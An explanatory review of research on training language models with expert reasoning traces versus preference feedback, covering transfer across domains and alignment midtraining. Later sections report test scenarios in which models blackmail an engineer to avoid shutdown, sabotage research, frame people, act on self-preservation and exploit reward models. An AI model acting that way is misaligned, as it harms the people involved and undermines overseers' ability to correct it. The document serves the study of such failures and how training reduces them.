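No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would have to train one copy of a model on experts' reasoning traces and another on the same experts' preferences, with the same amount spent on each. Zou and Xu's creative-writing study, for example, included no model trained on preferences. Experiments that test parts of the question suggest that experts' reasons can add to what a model learns from their preferences, but they give little support for dropping the preferences.

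### What a comparison leaves out

The doctor can only pick draft A or draft B, so the choice carries at most one bit of information. It carries less if the developers could have guessed it. If they were already 90% sure the doctor would pick A, learning the choice gives them 0.47 bits on average.

Suppose the developers have eight equally plausible theories about how the doctor judges replies. Even the best comparison is guaranteed to rule out only half of them, so the developers should expect to need at least three comparisons, and more if the doctor is inconsistent. A badly chosen pair may rule out none. For instance, the doctor may have chosen draft A for its advice, length or tone. To separate these theories, the developers need other pairs, such as a long, safe reply and a short, dangerous one, whereas in the note the doctor names the bleeding risk straight away.

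Ranking more replies provides more information. Four replies have 24 possible orders, so ranking them can provide up to 4.6 bits. But *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a ranking still leaves out how strongly the person prefers one answer, and why.

Training on comparisons can make a good model worse. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) starts with a language model that predicts the results of actions. Its estimates of a hazard were initially off by only 2.4 percentage points. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occur in the test setting, while training on actual outcomes moved at most 1.4 points. A different training formula that took the judge into account also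 kept the shift that small, so the comparisons weren't the only cause.

A reasoning trace contains far more information than the one bit in a pairwise preference, but much of it is wording, and learning an expert's wording made some models worse at mathematics. The reason an expert gives may also not be the one that led to their decision. One way to test whether stated reasons are useful is to check whether they help predict what people do.

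### Thinking aloud about gambles

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) used data from 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. Such choices are hard to interpret on their own, because someone who takes a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 might have weighed the amounts against the odds, or might always take the certain option.

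For each person, Llama-3.1-70B wrote short programs that might describe how that person decided, repeatedly trying to improve on its best one. In one condition it saw only the person's choices, and in the other it also saw what the person had said. The researchers scored the programs on ten choices kept out of the prompt, which left nine choices in it, carrying at most nine bits of information.

With the think-aloud records, the best program fitted the ten choices better for 59.7% of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The type of program changed for 69.4% of people. For example, 57% of the programs that had mainly compared the two options directly were replaced by ones that first combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each option.

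The improvement in fit supports the information argument, since several explanations fit the same few choices and people's words helped distinguish between them. The 69.4% is harder to interpret because the search involves chance, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often a second search on the choices alone would also have produced a different type of program. The ten test choices also guided the search in both conditions, so they weren't a fully independent test.

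He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, ran an experiment closer to preference feedback. Their 32 trained annotators chose between two chatbot answers or marked themselves neutral, then watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud. The researchers gave a language model one to eight of a person's past judgements and had it predict new ones. Adding the person's explanations to those judgements raised the model's accuracy from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness and from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness.

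These gains are small given the time needed to collect the explanations, which took roughly five times as long per item as logging what annotators did on screen while they judged. Showing the model four past judgements instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 points on helpfulness and 5.6 on harmlessness, averaged over all the kinds of data the researchers tried. If annotators' time is fixed, more judgements might therefore work as well as more explanations, at least until the benefit levels off, which happened here at about four judgements. The method also didn't reliably beat always guessing the annotator's most common answer.

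### The case for preferences

Judging is often easier than producing, so a person's preferences can teach a model to outperform that person. Many people can tell a good violinist from a bad one without being able to play. Suppose the quality of a model's replies follows a bell curve, and a doctor's own replies are one standard deviation better than the model's average. If the doctor can reliably pick the best of 16 replies, that reply will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the model's average. Training the model towards that reply therefore sets a higher target than training it to imitate the doctor. This only works while the doctor can recognise the best reply, which gets harder as the replies improve.

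Comparisons also cover the model's own mistakes, which an expert's traces leave out. If the model often calls warfarin a painkiller, the error will turn up in its drafts and the doctor will reject them. A written criticism of the draft would catch the mistake too, and would also explain what was wrong.

### InstructGPT, LIMA and personal style

The InstructGPT project compared training on demonstrations alone with training on demonstrations and then preferences. Labellers preferred the answers of the model trained on both to those of the largest demonstration-only model 73.4% of the time. The model trained on both had more human input, because contractors ranked answers as well as writing demonstrations. The demonstrations were finished answers, without the reasoning behind them.

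The test favoured preference training too, because the model was trained on human preferences and then judged by them. But the model hadn't just learned the quirks of the labellers who supplied its training data. Other labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as they did. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labellers' preferences and tested them on the rest, accuracy at predicting preferences fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%.

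LIMA, a 2023 project led by researchers at Meta, challenged the idea that a good chatbot needs preference training. The team fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference feedback. People often judged its answers as good as those of chatbots with far more training. The result showed how much a strong base model can learn from a few good examples. But the other chatbots were built on different base models, so the comparison couldn't show what LIMA would have gained from preference training.

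*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of feedback for a single person. Its method, DITTO, fine-tunes a model on fewer than ten of the person's texts. The model then writes its own versions, and DPO trains it to prefer the person's texts to its own, and its later attempts to its earlier ones, so the person doesn't have to compare anything. It took more than 500 preference judgements to match four demonstrations. If a demonstration takes ten minutes and a comparison takes one, the demonstrations would take 40 minutes and the comparisons more than eight hours.

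DITTO's task suited demonstrations because the aim was to copy one person's writing. A few emails reveal far more about someone's style than a choice between two drafts that both sound wrong. Pairing expert texts with model texts doesn't always work so well, as a simpler version did no better than plain imitation in the RARO experiments. Like the InstructGPT contractors, DITTO's users supplied finished texts without the thinking behind them.

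### Learning to reason from safety rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) presents a method that trains a model on reasoning about written rules. It argues that earlier safety training made models work out the desired behaviour from large sets of labelled examples. In RLHF, the written rules only help to produce the labels, and the model never sees the rules.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant safety rules in the prompt along with a user's request, and the model reasons about the rules before answering. A reward model that can see the rules filters the results. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn the rules and how to apply them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, again using a reward model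 that can see the rules.

In one published example, a user sends an encoded message asking how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message, identifies that the user wants to avoid the police, recalls the policy on illicit behaviour and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1, which it trained this way, was better than GPT-4o and other leading models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Those models differed from o1 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the safety reasoning. Because people wrote the rules but didn't write or label the traces, the result supports giving a model explicit standards more than it supports recording how experts think.

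The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* raises the worry that a smarter model might treat its reasoning as a performance. The author recalls a history teacher who graded pupils' reflections on how they had done their homework. The pupils all described careful research, though they had really used Wikipedia. The post notes that OpenAI limited this risk by selecting traces only for fine-tuning and not grading the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

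Later work on smaller models found that training on safety reasoning doesn't fully replace a model's old behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had seven reasoning models write safety traces and trained six ordinary chat models on them. The trained models still gave some harmful answers, often to requests they handled safely more than half the time. When a trained model gave a harmful answer, its internal state tended to be closer to that of the original model, which suggests that the answer came from behaviour that had survived the training.

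Pathmanathan and Huang used this to pick the safest of eight answers, choosing the one whose internal state was least like the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test, and it still helped after reinforcement learning. They also found that the safest teacher didn't always produce the safest student. Traces from a weak teacher with 1.5 billion parameters cut a 14-billion-parameter student's scores on general tests by about half.

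### The same preferences, with and without reasons

The closest test of what reasons add to preferences comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They used HelpSteer3, a collection of expert preferences in which the annotators also explained their choices. They trained pairs of reward models that write down reasons before giving a verdict. In each pair, one model earned a reward whenever its verdict matched the annotator's. The other's reward also depended on its reasons:

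$$R=R_{\text{verdict}}\times\frac{1}{n}\sum_k P_k\,m_k$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches and 0 otherwise. $n$ is the number of reasons the annotator gave, and $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise. $P_k$ is the share of the model's first $k$ reasons that match.

Suppose the doctor rejected draft B because of the bleeding risk and because it wrongly suggested that food makes ibuprofen safe. The model also picks A, but lists B's friendly tone first, then the doctor's two reasons. Its reward is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58. If it had put the tone last, it would have earned 1.

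The table shows the reward models' average accuracy on two tests of judgement. It also gives the scores of two chatbots, each trained with one of the 30-billion-parameter reward models.

| Measure | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 14B reward model | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy, 30B reward model | 80.3% | 84.6% |
| Chatbot, hard prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Chatbot, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |

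The difference on hard prompts is within the margin of error, but the difference on creative writing is clear. Training on verdicts alone also made the reward model's reasoning worse. The share of the annotators' reasons that it found fell from 25% to 21%, while the share rose to 37% for the model trained on both verdicts and reasons. The share of its own reasons that only praised the winner, without comparing it to the alternative, rose from 18% to 62%.

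Reasons couldn't replace the verdicts, though. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them. The comparison also didn't hold annotation effort equal, because the better model had extra information from the annotators. The researchers say this adds little work, since many projects already ask annotators for reasons to make them judge more carefully. But these reasons only list what is wrong with two replies, which is much less than a trace of how an expert would write one.

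Other experiments suggest that human reasons may not be needed for this kind of gain. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested reasons on sequences of actions instead of text. Adding reasons to the preferences raised annotators' approval of the results from 33% to 65% in one setting and from 23% to 67% in another. Adding a regularisation term, which restrains the reward model during training, raised approval to 68% and 82% without any reasons, and using both did no better.

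A model may also be able to supply the reasons. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a model that wrote explanations for existing preferences between images. About 72% of the explanations passed a consistency check. The researchers trained a reward model on these explanations with 10 to 20 times less data than usual, and they credit the saving to what the explaining model already knew. Experts' own reasons would have to work better than these cheaper ones to be worth collecting.

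### Reasoning trained with a preference reward

Developers can also use preference feedback to train a model to reason. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, had models write a chain of thought before answering ordinary requests, such as planning meals. They scored only the answer, using a reward model fitted to human preferences. For every model trained this way, they trained another with the same reward but no chain of thought.

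Most of the models first imitated examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's real chain of thought is hidden, so the researchers asked it to write simulated reasoning traces. Half the models learned from both the traces and the answers, and the other half from the answers alone. The table shows the average score on three chat tests, before and after GRPO training with the preference reward.

| Starting model | Answers only | Traces and answers | Answers only, then preference reward | Traces and answers, then preference reward |
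|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

Reasoning and the preference reward each improved every model, but the preference reward helped far more, adding 15 to 25 points compared with 1 to 8 for reasoning. The two also worked well together, and the Instruct models gained more from reasoning when the preference reward was also used.

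These figures don't show that preferences are three times as valuable as expert traces, because Gemini wrote the traces and the chat tests resemble what the preference reward trains for. Reasoning still added between 5 and 6 points to the results of preference training when Bhaskar and colleagues skipped the stage of imitating Gemini's traces and just prompted the pretrained models to think first. Outside chat, reasoning didn't always help. On a creative-writing test, the score of the model trained from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.2 to 80.9 with reasoning, while the other models' scores rose.

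### Written criticism as a source of reward

In the experiments above, the expert's judgement stays fixed while the model being trained changes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, instead kept collecting new criticism during training. They used models in place of human experts. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed plans for alignment research by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

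The expert wrote a detailed assessment of each output and gave it a score. A reward model about as capable as the model in training learned to reproduce these assessments, then took over the grading. Every few hundred steps, the expert assessed a fresh batch of outputs and the reward model trained on them. These updates matter because a model in training gradually learns to produce outputs that its reward model overrates.

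For comparison, the researchers also trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. With written criticism, Qwen3-8B achieved the same improvement with a third as many expert assessments, and about 80% of it with up to 20 times fewer. Haiku 4.5 achieved the same improvement with ten times fewer. The researchers ran each experiment only once or twice.

The expert's written feedback mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained only on scores, with as much data as the most expensive version, was much easier to exploit. Within 200 steps of each update, the stories were getting worse by the expert's standards while the reward kept rising. When Ye and Benton used only the written feedback, it worked as well as using both.

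Simply putting the feedback in the reward model's prompt was less successful, achieving up to 35% of the possible improvement for both models. That was well above the 8% that a reward model with no expert feedback achieved for Qwen3-8B, but below the 39% it achieved for Haiku 4.5.

This is some of the best evidence for written reasons in areas without answer keys, but the comparison is with numerical scores, not choices between two outputs. The training also needed more feedback than many human experts could provide. For Qwen3-8B, the fine-tuning version that needed the least feedback began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 would take a person 500 hours.

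### Preferences in full training pipelines

Developers who use both kinds of feedback usually start with demonstrations, as the InstructGPT team did. Experiments with simulated robots support this order. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons worked better than the comparisons alone or the comparisons followed by the demonstration. However, later training may erase information found only in the demonstrations, according to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025).

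Developers still use preference feedback to train reasoning models. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes a Korean and English model from the company NAVER. Its training began with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, continued with verifiable rewards and a stage that taught it to control the length of its reasoning, and ended with RLHF.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on reasoning traces, then began reinforcement learning with RLHF, using a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. Later stages used verifiable rewards for instruction following, mathematics and programming. The reward model received only the final answer, and the RLHF prompts included no mathematics or code. The table shows how the RLHF stage changed the 14-billion-parameter model.

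| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat) | 73.9% | 93.1% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 63.1% | 72.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 68.6% | 56.2% |

The gain in programming is surprising because the model practised on no programming prompts at this stage, although some of the preferences used to train the reward model concerned code. The researchers think RLHF helped by making the model's reasoning less wordy and repetitive. The drop on IFEval shows a weakness of relying on preferences, since an answer that people would like can still break the requirements the test checks, such as word limits.

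In the next stage, Wang, Lee and colleagues trained this model with a reward that combined both criteria. An answer that followed its instructions received 1 point plus a bonus between 0 and 1 based on the preference model's score, while an answer that broke an instruction received 0. With a verifiable reward alone, if the instruction were to write a summary in under 300 words, a poor summary within the limit would score as high as a good one. After all the stages, the model scored 81.9% on IFEval and 89.5% on ArenaHard.

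This pipeline used human judgement mainly in its preference data. People had annotated more than half of the 82,000 preference pairs, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the reasoning the model imitated for programming problems.

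## Does the learning carry over to other domains?

The 14-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade model improved at programming during a training stage that included no programming prompts. Expert traces would be far more useful if training on them had similar effects, because nobody can record a doctor's reasoning about every drug and every patient.

Suppose developers train a model on a doctor's notes about patients who take warfarin, and then say that the training generalised. They could mean any of three things:

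- **Other abilities survive.** The model is as good at arithmetic and programming as it was before.
- **Related tasks improve.** The model gives better advice to a patient who takes apixaban, another drug that slows clotting, and asks about naproxen.
- **A principle carries over.** The doctor asked about the knee before recommending anything, and the model now asks a tenant who wants to withhold rent what the lease says.

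A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. It may keep all its earlier abilities without learning anything that applies outside warfarin, or it may learn to ask about missing facts but get worse at arithmetic.

### Science questions after mathematics training

Mendes and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition problems and Qwen3 on olympiad proofs, both with DAIL, a method in which the model expands the expert's solutions before learning from them. The token limits in the table apply to Qwen3's reasoning.

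| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@128 before | Pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 34.1% | 35.1% | 85.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3, 512 tokens | 46.2% | 46.9% | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3, 1,024 tokens | 48.9% | 49.8% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3, 2,048 tokens | 51.4% | 52.1% | 93.4% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3, 4,096 tokens | 55.1% | 54.7% | 93.4% | 96.0% |

On a single attempt, no score moved by more than a point. Qwen3's pass@128 scores rose, but each by only three to six questions, and pass@128 is a poor measure for a multiple-choice test. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 128 attempts. The higher scores may mean that Qwen3 can now work out answers it used to miss, or only that its answers vary more.

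The single-attempt scores are decent evidence that DAIL did little harm to performance outside mathematics, but weak evidence that learning from mathematicians made the models better at science. Mendes and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as out-of-domain generalisation.

The researchers also applied DAIL to mazes, a puzzle about rot spreading through a grid of oranges, software tool use, and healthcare questions. They trained on each domain separately before testing on it, so these experiments show whether the method works in other domains, not whether learning carries over from one to another. The healthcare test is the closest to the case of the warfarin patient, and there the overall score stayed at 0.16. The model's score for taking context into account rose from zero to 0.09, but its score for following instructions fell from 0.63 to 0.57.

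### A reward learned in one subject and used in another

A learned reward might transfer to other domains better than a learned way of writing. Fanconi and colleagues tested this with R-AIRL, which uses expert examples to train a critic to tell good reasoning from bad. They trained critics on arithmetic, medical or mixed academic questions, then used each critic to choose among 16 answers from a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned by imitation. The critics were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B models, so each critic judged another model's answers.

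All 18 combinations of critic and test did better than a random choice among the 16 answers. In 12 of them, the critic had trained on a different dataset from the one it was judging, and gains reached 13.0 percentage points. Random choice is a weak baseline, however, since majority voting also works well with 16 answers and needs no critic.

The result supports the claim about related tasks, but only for judging answers. Fanconi and colleagues didn't train a model with the arithmetic critic's reward and then test it on medicine. We also don't know what the critics learned that transferred between subjects. A critic that had learned to give lower scores to rambling or unfinished reasoning would help in all three subjects, even if it had learned nothing about medicine.

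### Does imitation memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning teaches models to generalise, while imitation leads them to memorise. They usually cite a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, which used an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. According to *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), models trained with supervised fine-tuning in that study tended to memorise the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar versions of the tasks, while those trained with reinforcement learning did better. The same paper found that reinforcement learning consistently beat fine-tuning at legal translation. It also cites a medical study in which reinforcement learning led by eight points on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions.

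This fits the off-policy weakness of imitation, which an unfamiliar task is likely to make worse.

But some of the failures may come from stopping training too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that as models learned to imitate long chains of thought, their performance in other domains first fell, then recovered and rose above where it started. Researchers who tested a model during the dip would conclude that imitation harms generalisation, when longer training might have improved it.

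Transfer also depended on the quality of the traces and the strength of the model being trained. Training on long traces with verified answers consistently improved performance in other domains, while training on low-quality solutions broadly reduced it. Stronger models trained on a toy arithmetic game learned to backtrack and used the skill on other tasks, whereas weaker ones mostly copied the length of the traces. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models generalised better after imitating chains of thought for a diverse set of prompts than after reinforcement learning.

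In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, the models' reasoning improved across domains, but their safety got worse. Training can therefore help with related tasks and still damage other abilities, and a test of reasoning alone would not show the damage.

None of this settles how well a human expert's traces would transfer. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) notes that most fine-tuning research aims to improve reasoning within one domain, such as mathematics or code, and that transfer between domains has received little study.

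### Learning from demonstrations with less forgetting

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe a way to train a model on its own outputs when developers have only demonstrations. As in DAIL, the teacher is a copy of the model that is shown the expert's demonstration. Unlike in DAIL, the student writes its own response during training and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

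The researchers show that this amounts to reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $c$ the demonstration and $y$ the student's response. The reward is positive for text that the demonstration makes more likely. Suppose the student is writing to the warfarin patient and reaches the name of a painkiller. If seeing the doctor's reply raises the probability of "paracetamol" from 0.2 to 0.8, that word earns 1.39. If it lowers the probability of "ibuprofen" from 0.5 to 0.05, that word earns −2.30. Nobody has to design a reward or train a critic.

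The method relies on the model understanding a demonstration in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without a demonstration and for 100% with one. The model with the demonstration, which serves as the teacher, also diverged less from the original model (0.68) than a model trained by ordinary imitation did (1.26), and models that diverge less tend to forget less.

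Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions, and checked it on six general tests, including programming and common-sense reasoning. Self-distillation was the only method they tried that improved the new skill without a significant loss elsewhere. When they taught one model all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills under self-distillation, but under ordinary imitation it lost each skill as soon as training moved on to the next one.

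In a further experiment, the model learned about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. On direct questions, such as which regions an earthquake affected, self-distillation scored 89% and ordinary imitation 80%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. Because the indirect questions concern the same disasters, these results show that the model could use what it had learned more flexibly, not that it improved at a different subject.

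The result most relevant to expert traces involved Olmo-3-7B-Think, which already writes long chains of thought. It was trained on medical data that had answers but no reasoning. Imitating the answers cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the length. If a model can already reason, an expert's answer may be enough without the expert's reasoning, as the RARO experiments also suggested.

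The method needs a capable student. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than imitation with a 3-billion-parameter model, about four points better with 7 billion, and seven points better with 14 billion. The method took roughly four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and it worked poorly for turning a model that doesn't write out its reasoning into one that does. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher that had been given a text. The method may not suit very hard problems, since Mendes and colleagues tried a similar approach on their small set of competition problems and the model learned extremely slowly.

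### Teaching Claude Why

These experiments mostly concern knowledge and skill. The best-known evidence that training on reasons can change how a model behaves in a very different situation comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to stop Claude from doing harm in fictional tests where harm would serve its goals. In one test, Claude works as an email agent, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. In the other tests, Claude can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

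The team first had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios, kept the responses in which it behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. The rate of misaligned behaviour, averaged over the three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses to scenarios that gave Claude a chance to misbehave. They added instructions to the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and removed them before training. Claude behaved well in both the earlier and the new responses, but in the new ones it more often discussed its ethics and values instead of simply ignoring the chance to misbehave. Training on the best version of the new responses cut the rate of misbehavior to about 3%.

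| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good actions and ethical reasoning (about 29 million) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites users' messages | 2% |
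| Advice, without the step that rewrites Claude's answers | 19% |

In the advice data, which is the important case for transfer, a user faces the dilemma and Claude can only give advice. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to go without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, explains who should make the decision, and suggests how to speed up approval. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests.

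After this training, Claude also reasoned differently in the blackmail test. In a published example, it lists five options, including blackmail, and decides to accept the shutdown because the company's leaders had properly approved it.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of Claude's alignment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on either the small or the large set of test-like scenarios. Training on test-like scenarios had reduced misbehaviour on the tests without making Claude much better behaved in general. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways.

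This is the strongest evidence in this area that a principle can carry over from one setting to another, but the settings were closer than they first appear. To create the advice data, the team gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles. The conversations had a different format from the tests, but the team chose their content with the same problem in mind.

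### Were the reasons responsible?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison between 15% and 3% supports this, because Claude behaved well in both sets of training data. The extra instructions probably also changed other things about the responses, such as tone and how readily Claude deferred to people.

The rewriting step complicates this explanation. To produce the advice data, Claude first wrote answers with instructions to follow its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. It then reread each answer beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without the rewriting, the rate fell only from 22% to 19%. The unrewritten answers were already advice about ethical dilemmas, and presumably most of them gave reasons, so giving reasons wasn't enough. Something about the quality of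 the rewritten answers made the difference, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

When the team used the preference model from Claude's RLHF training to choose which test-like responses to keep, the trained model did worse than the model at 15%. They suspect that the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. This result shows a weakness in one preference model used as a filter, but the team didn't train a model on people's preferences between responses to the same dilemmas, which would be the fair comparison.

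The experiment also provides little direct evidence about human experts, because Claude wrote the responses under a constitution and no human expert's trace was involved. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the advice data and learned from it, so the training text was close to what the model would have written anyway. An ethicist's notes might teach better judgement, but they would also differ from the model's own writing, and that mismatch made human mathematics so hard to learn from. The "reasoning" in these datasets is the explanation that Claude gives the user. The team turned off extended thinking, the private chain of thought that Claude can write before answering.

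### Teaching the principles before the examples

If reasons help a model to generalise, developers could teach the reasons directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material targeted the blackmail test, yet the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted after reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

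In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied this idea in more detail with open-weight models. A model spec describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, and here it consists of training the model on many model-written documents about the spec.

In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before this fine-tuning, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

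The cheese conversations fit both explanations, so the documents determined which one a model learned, just as the doctor's note determines the choice between the two drafts.

Li and colleagues then used tests much like Anthropic's, in which an email agent learns that the company may replace it. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations with no tools or emails. One comparison model skipped the midtraining and was fine-tuned on conversations that included a chain of thought, much as in the fine-tuning stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

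| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned | Qwen3-32B, misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with chains of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning alone came close to this. But with enough fine-tuning data, the Qwen3 model that learned from chains of thought caught up, and both approaches brought misaligned behaviour close to zero. Midtraining on principles may therefore reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed without improving the final result.

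The researchers also compared ways of writing the spec. They started from five rules and added either the reasons behind each rule or detailed subrules, keeping the two versions equally long. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour, but adding reasons did more to stop the models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, the rate of this behaviour fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules. For Qwen3, it fell from 6% to zero with reasons and to 2% with subrules.

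These results support the claim that a principle can carry over from conversation to action and from cheese to politics. They aren't fully independent of Anthropic's results, because several people worked on both projects. As with the advice data, the spec addressed the same motives the tests were designed to provoke.

### How easily the effect disappears

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust such effects are. They invented a charter that sets out how to assign crews to trading voyages and never mentions cost, and midtrained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the largest model, with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time.

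The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with ones in which the assistant violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only talked to the model would have missed the change.

They also left two of the charter's clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, to see whether the model would apply rules it had only read about. It followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the documents described these clauses without showing anyone applying them. The models therefore applied unpractised rules to some extent, but far less reliably than the rules they had practised. Most of these results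 come from a single training run in an invented setting.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a more negative result. OpenAI midtrained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on fictional accounts of AIs that behaved well, and another copy on accounts of AIs that behaved badly. The first copy gave better answers on multiple-choice questions close to these stories. The two copies scored about the same on most chat tests, and when they acted as agents, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained without the stories.

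The disagreement with Anthropic may come from what happened after midtraining. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which could reinforce what the documents had taught. OpenAI trained its models on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. The documents also differed, since OpenAI's were stories about individual choices and didn't discuss a spec. Baines and colleagues also found that the kind of later training matters. In one of their models, reading the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning.

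### When no change is good news

Several of these experiments found no change in some other domain. That is a success only if the lesson should not apply there.

Learning about plot, for example, shouldn't change how a model answers factual questions. Zou and Xu were therefore right to hope for no change on their factual questions, but their test was too small to confirm that there was none.

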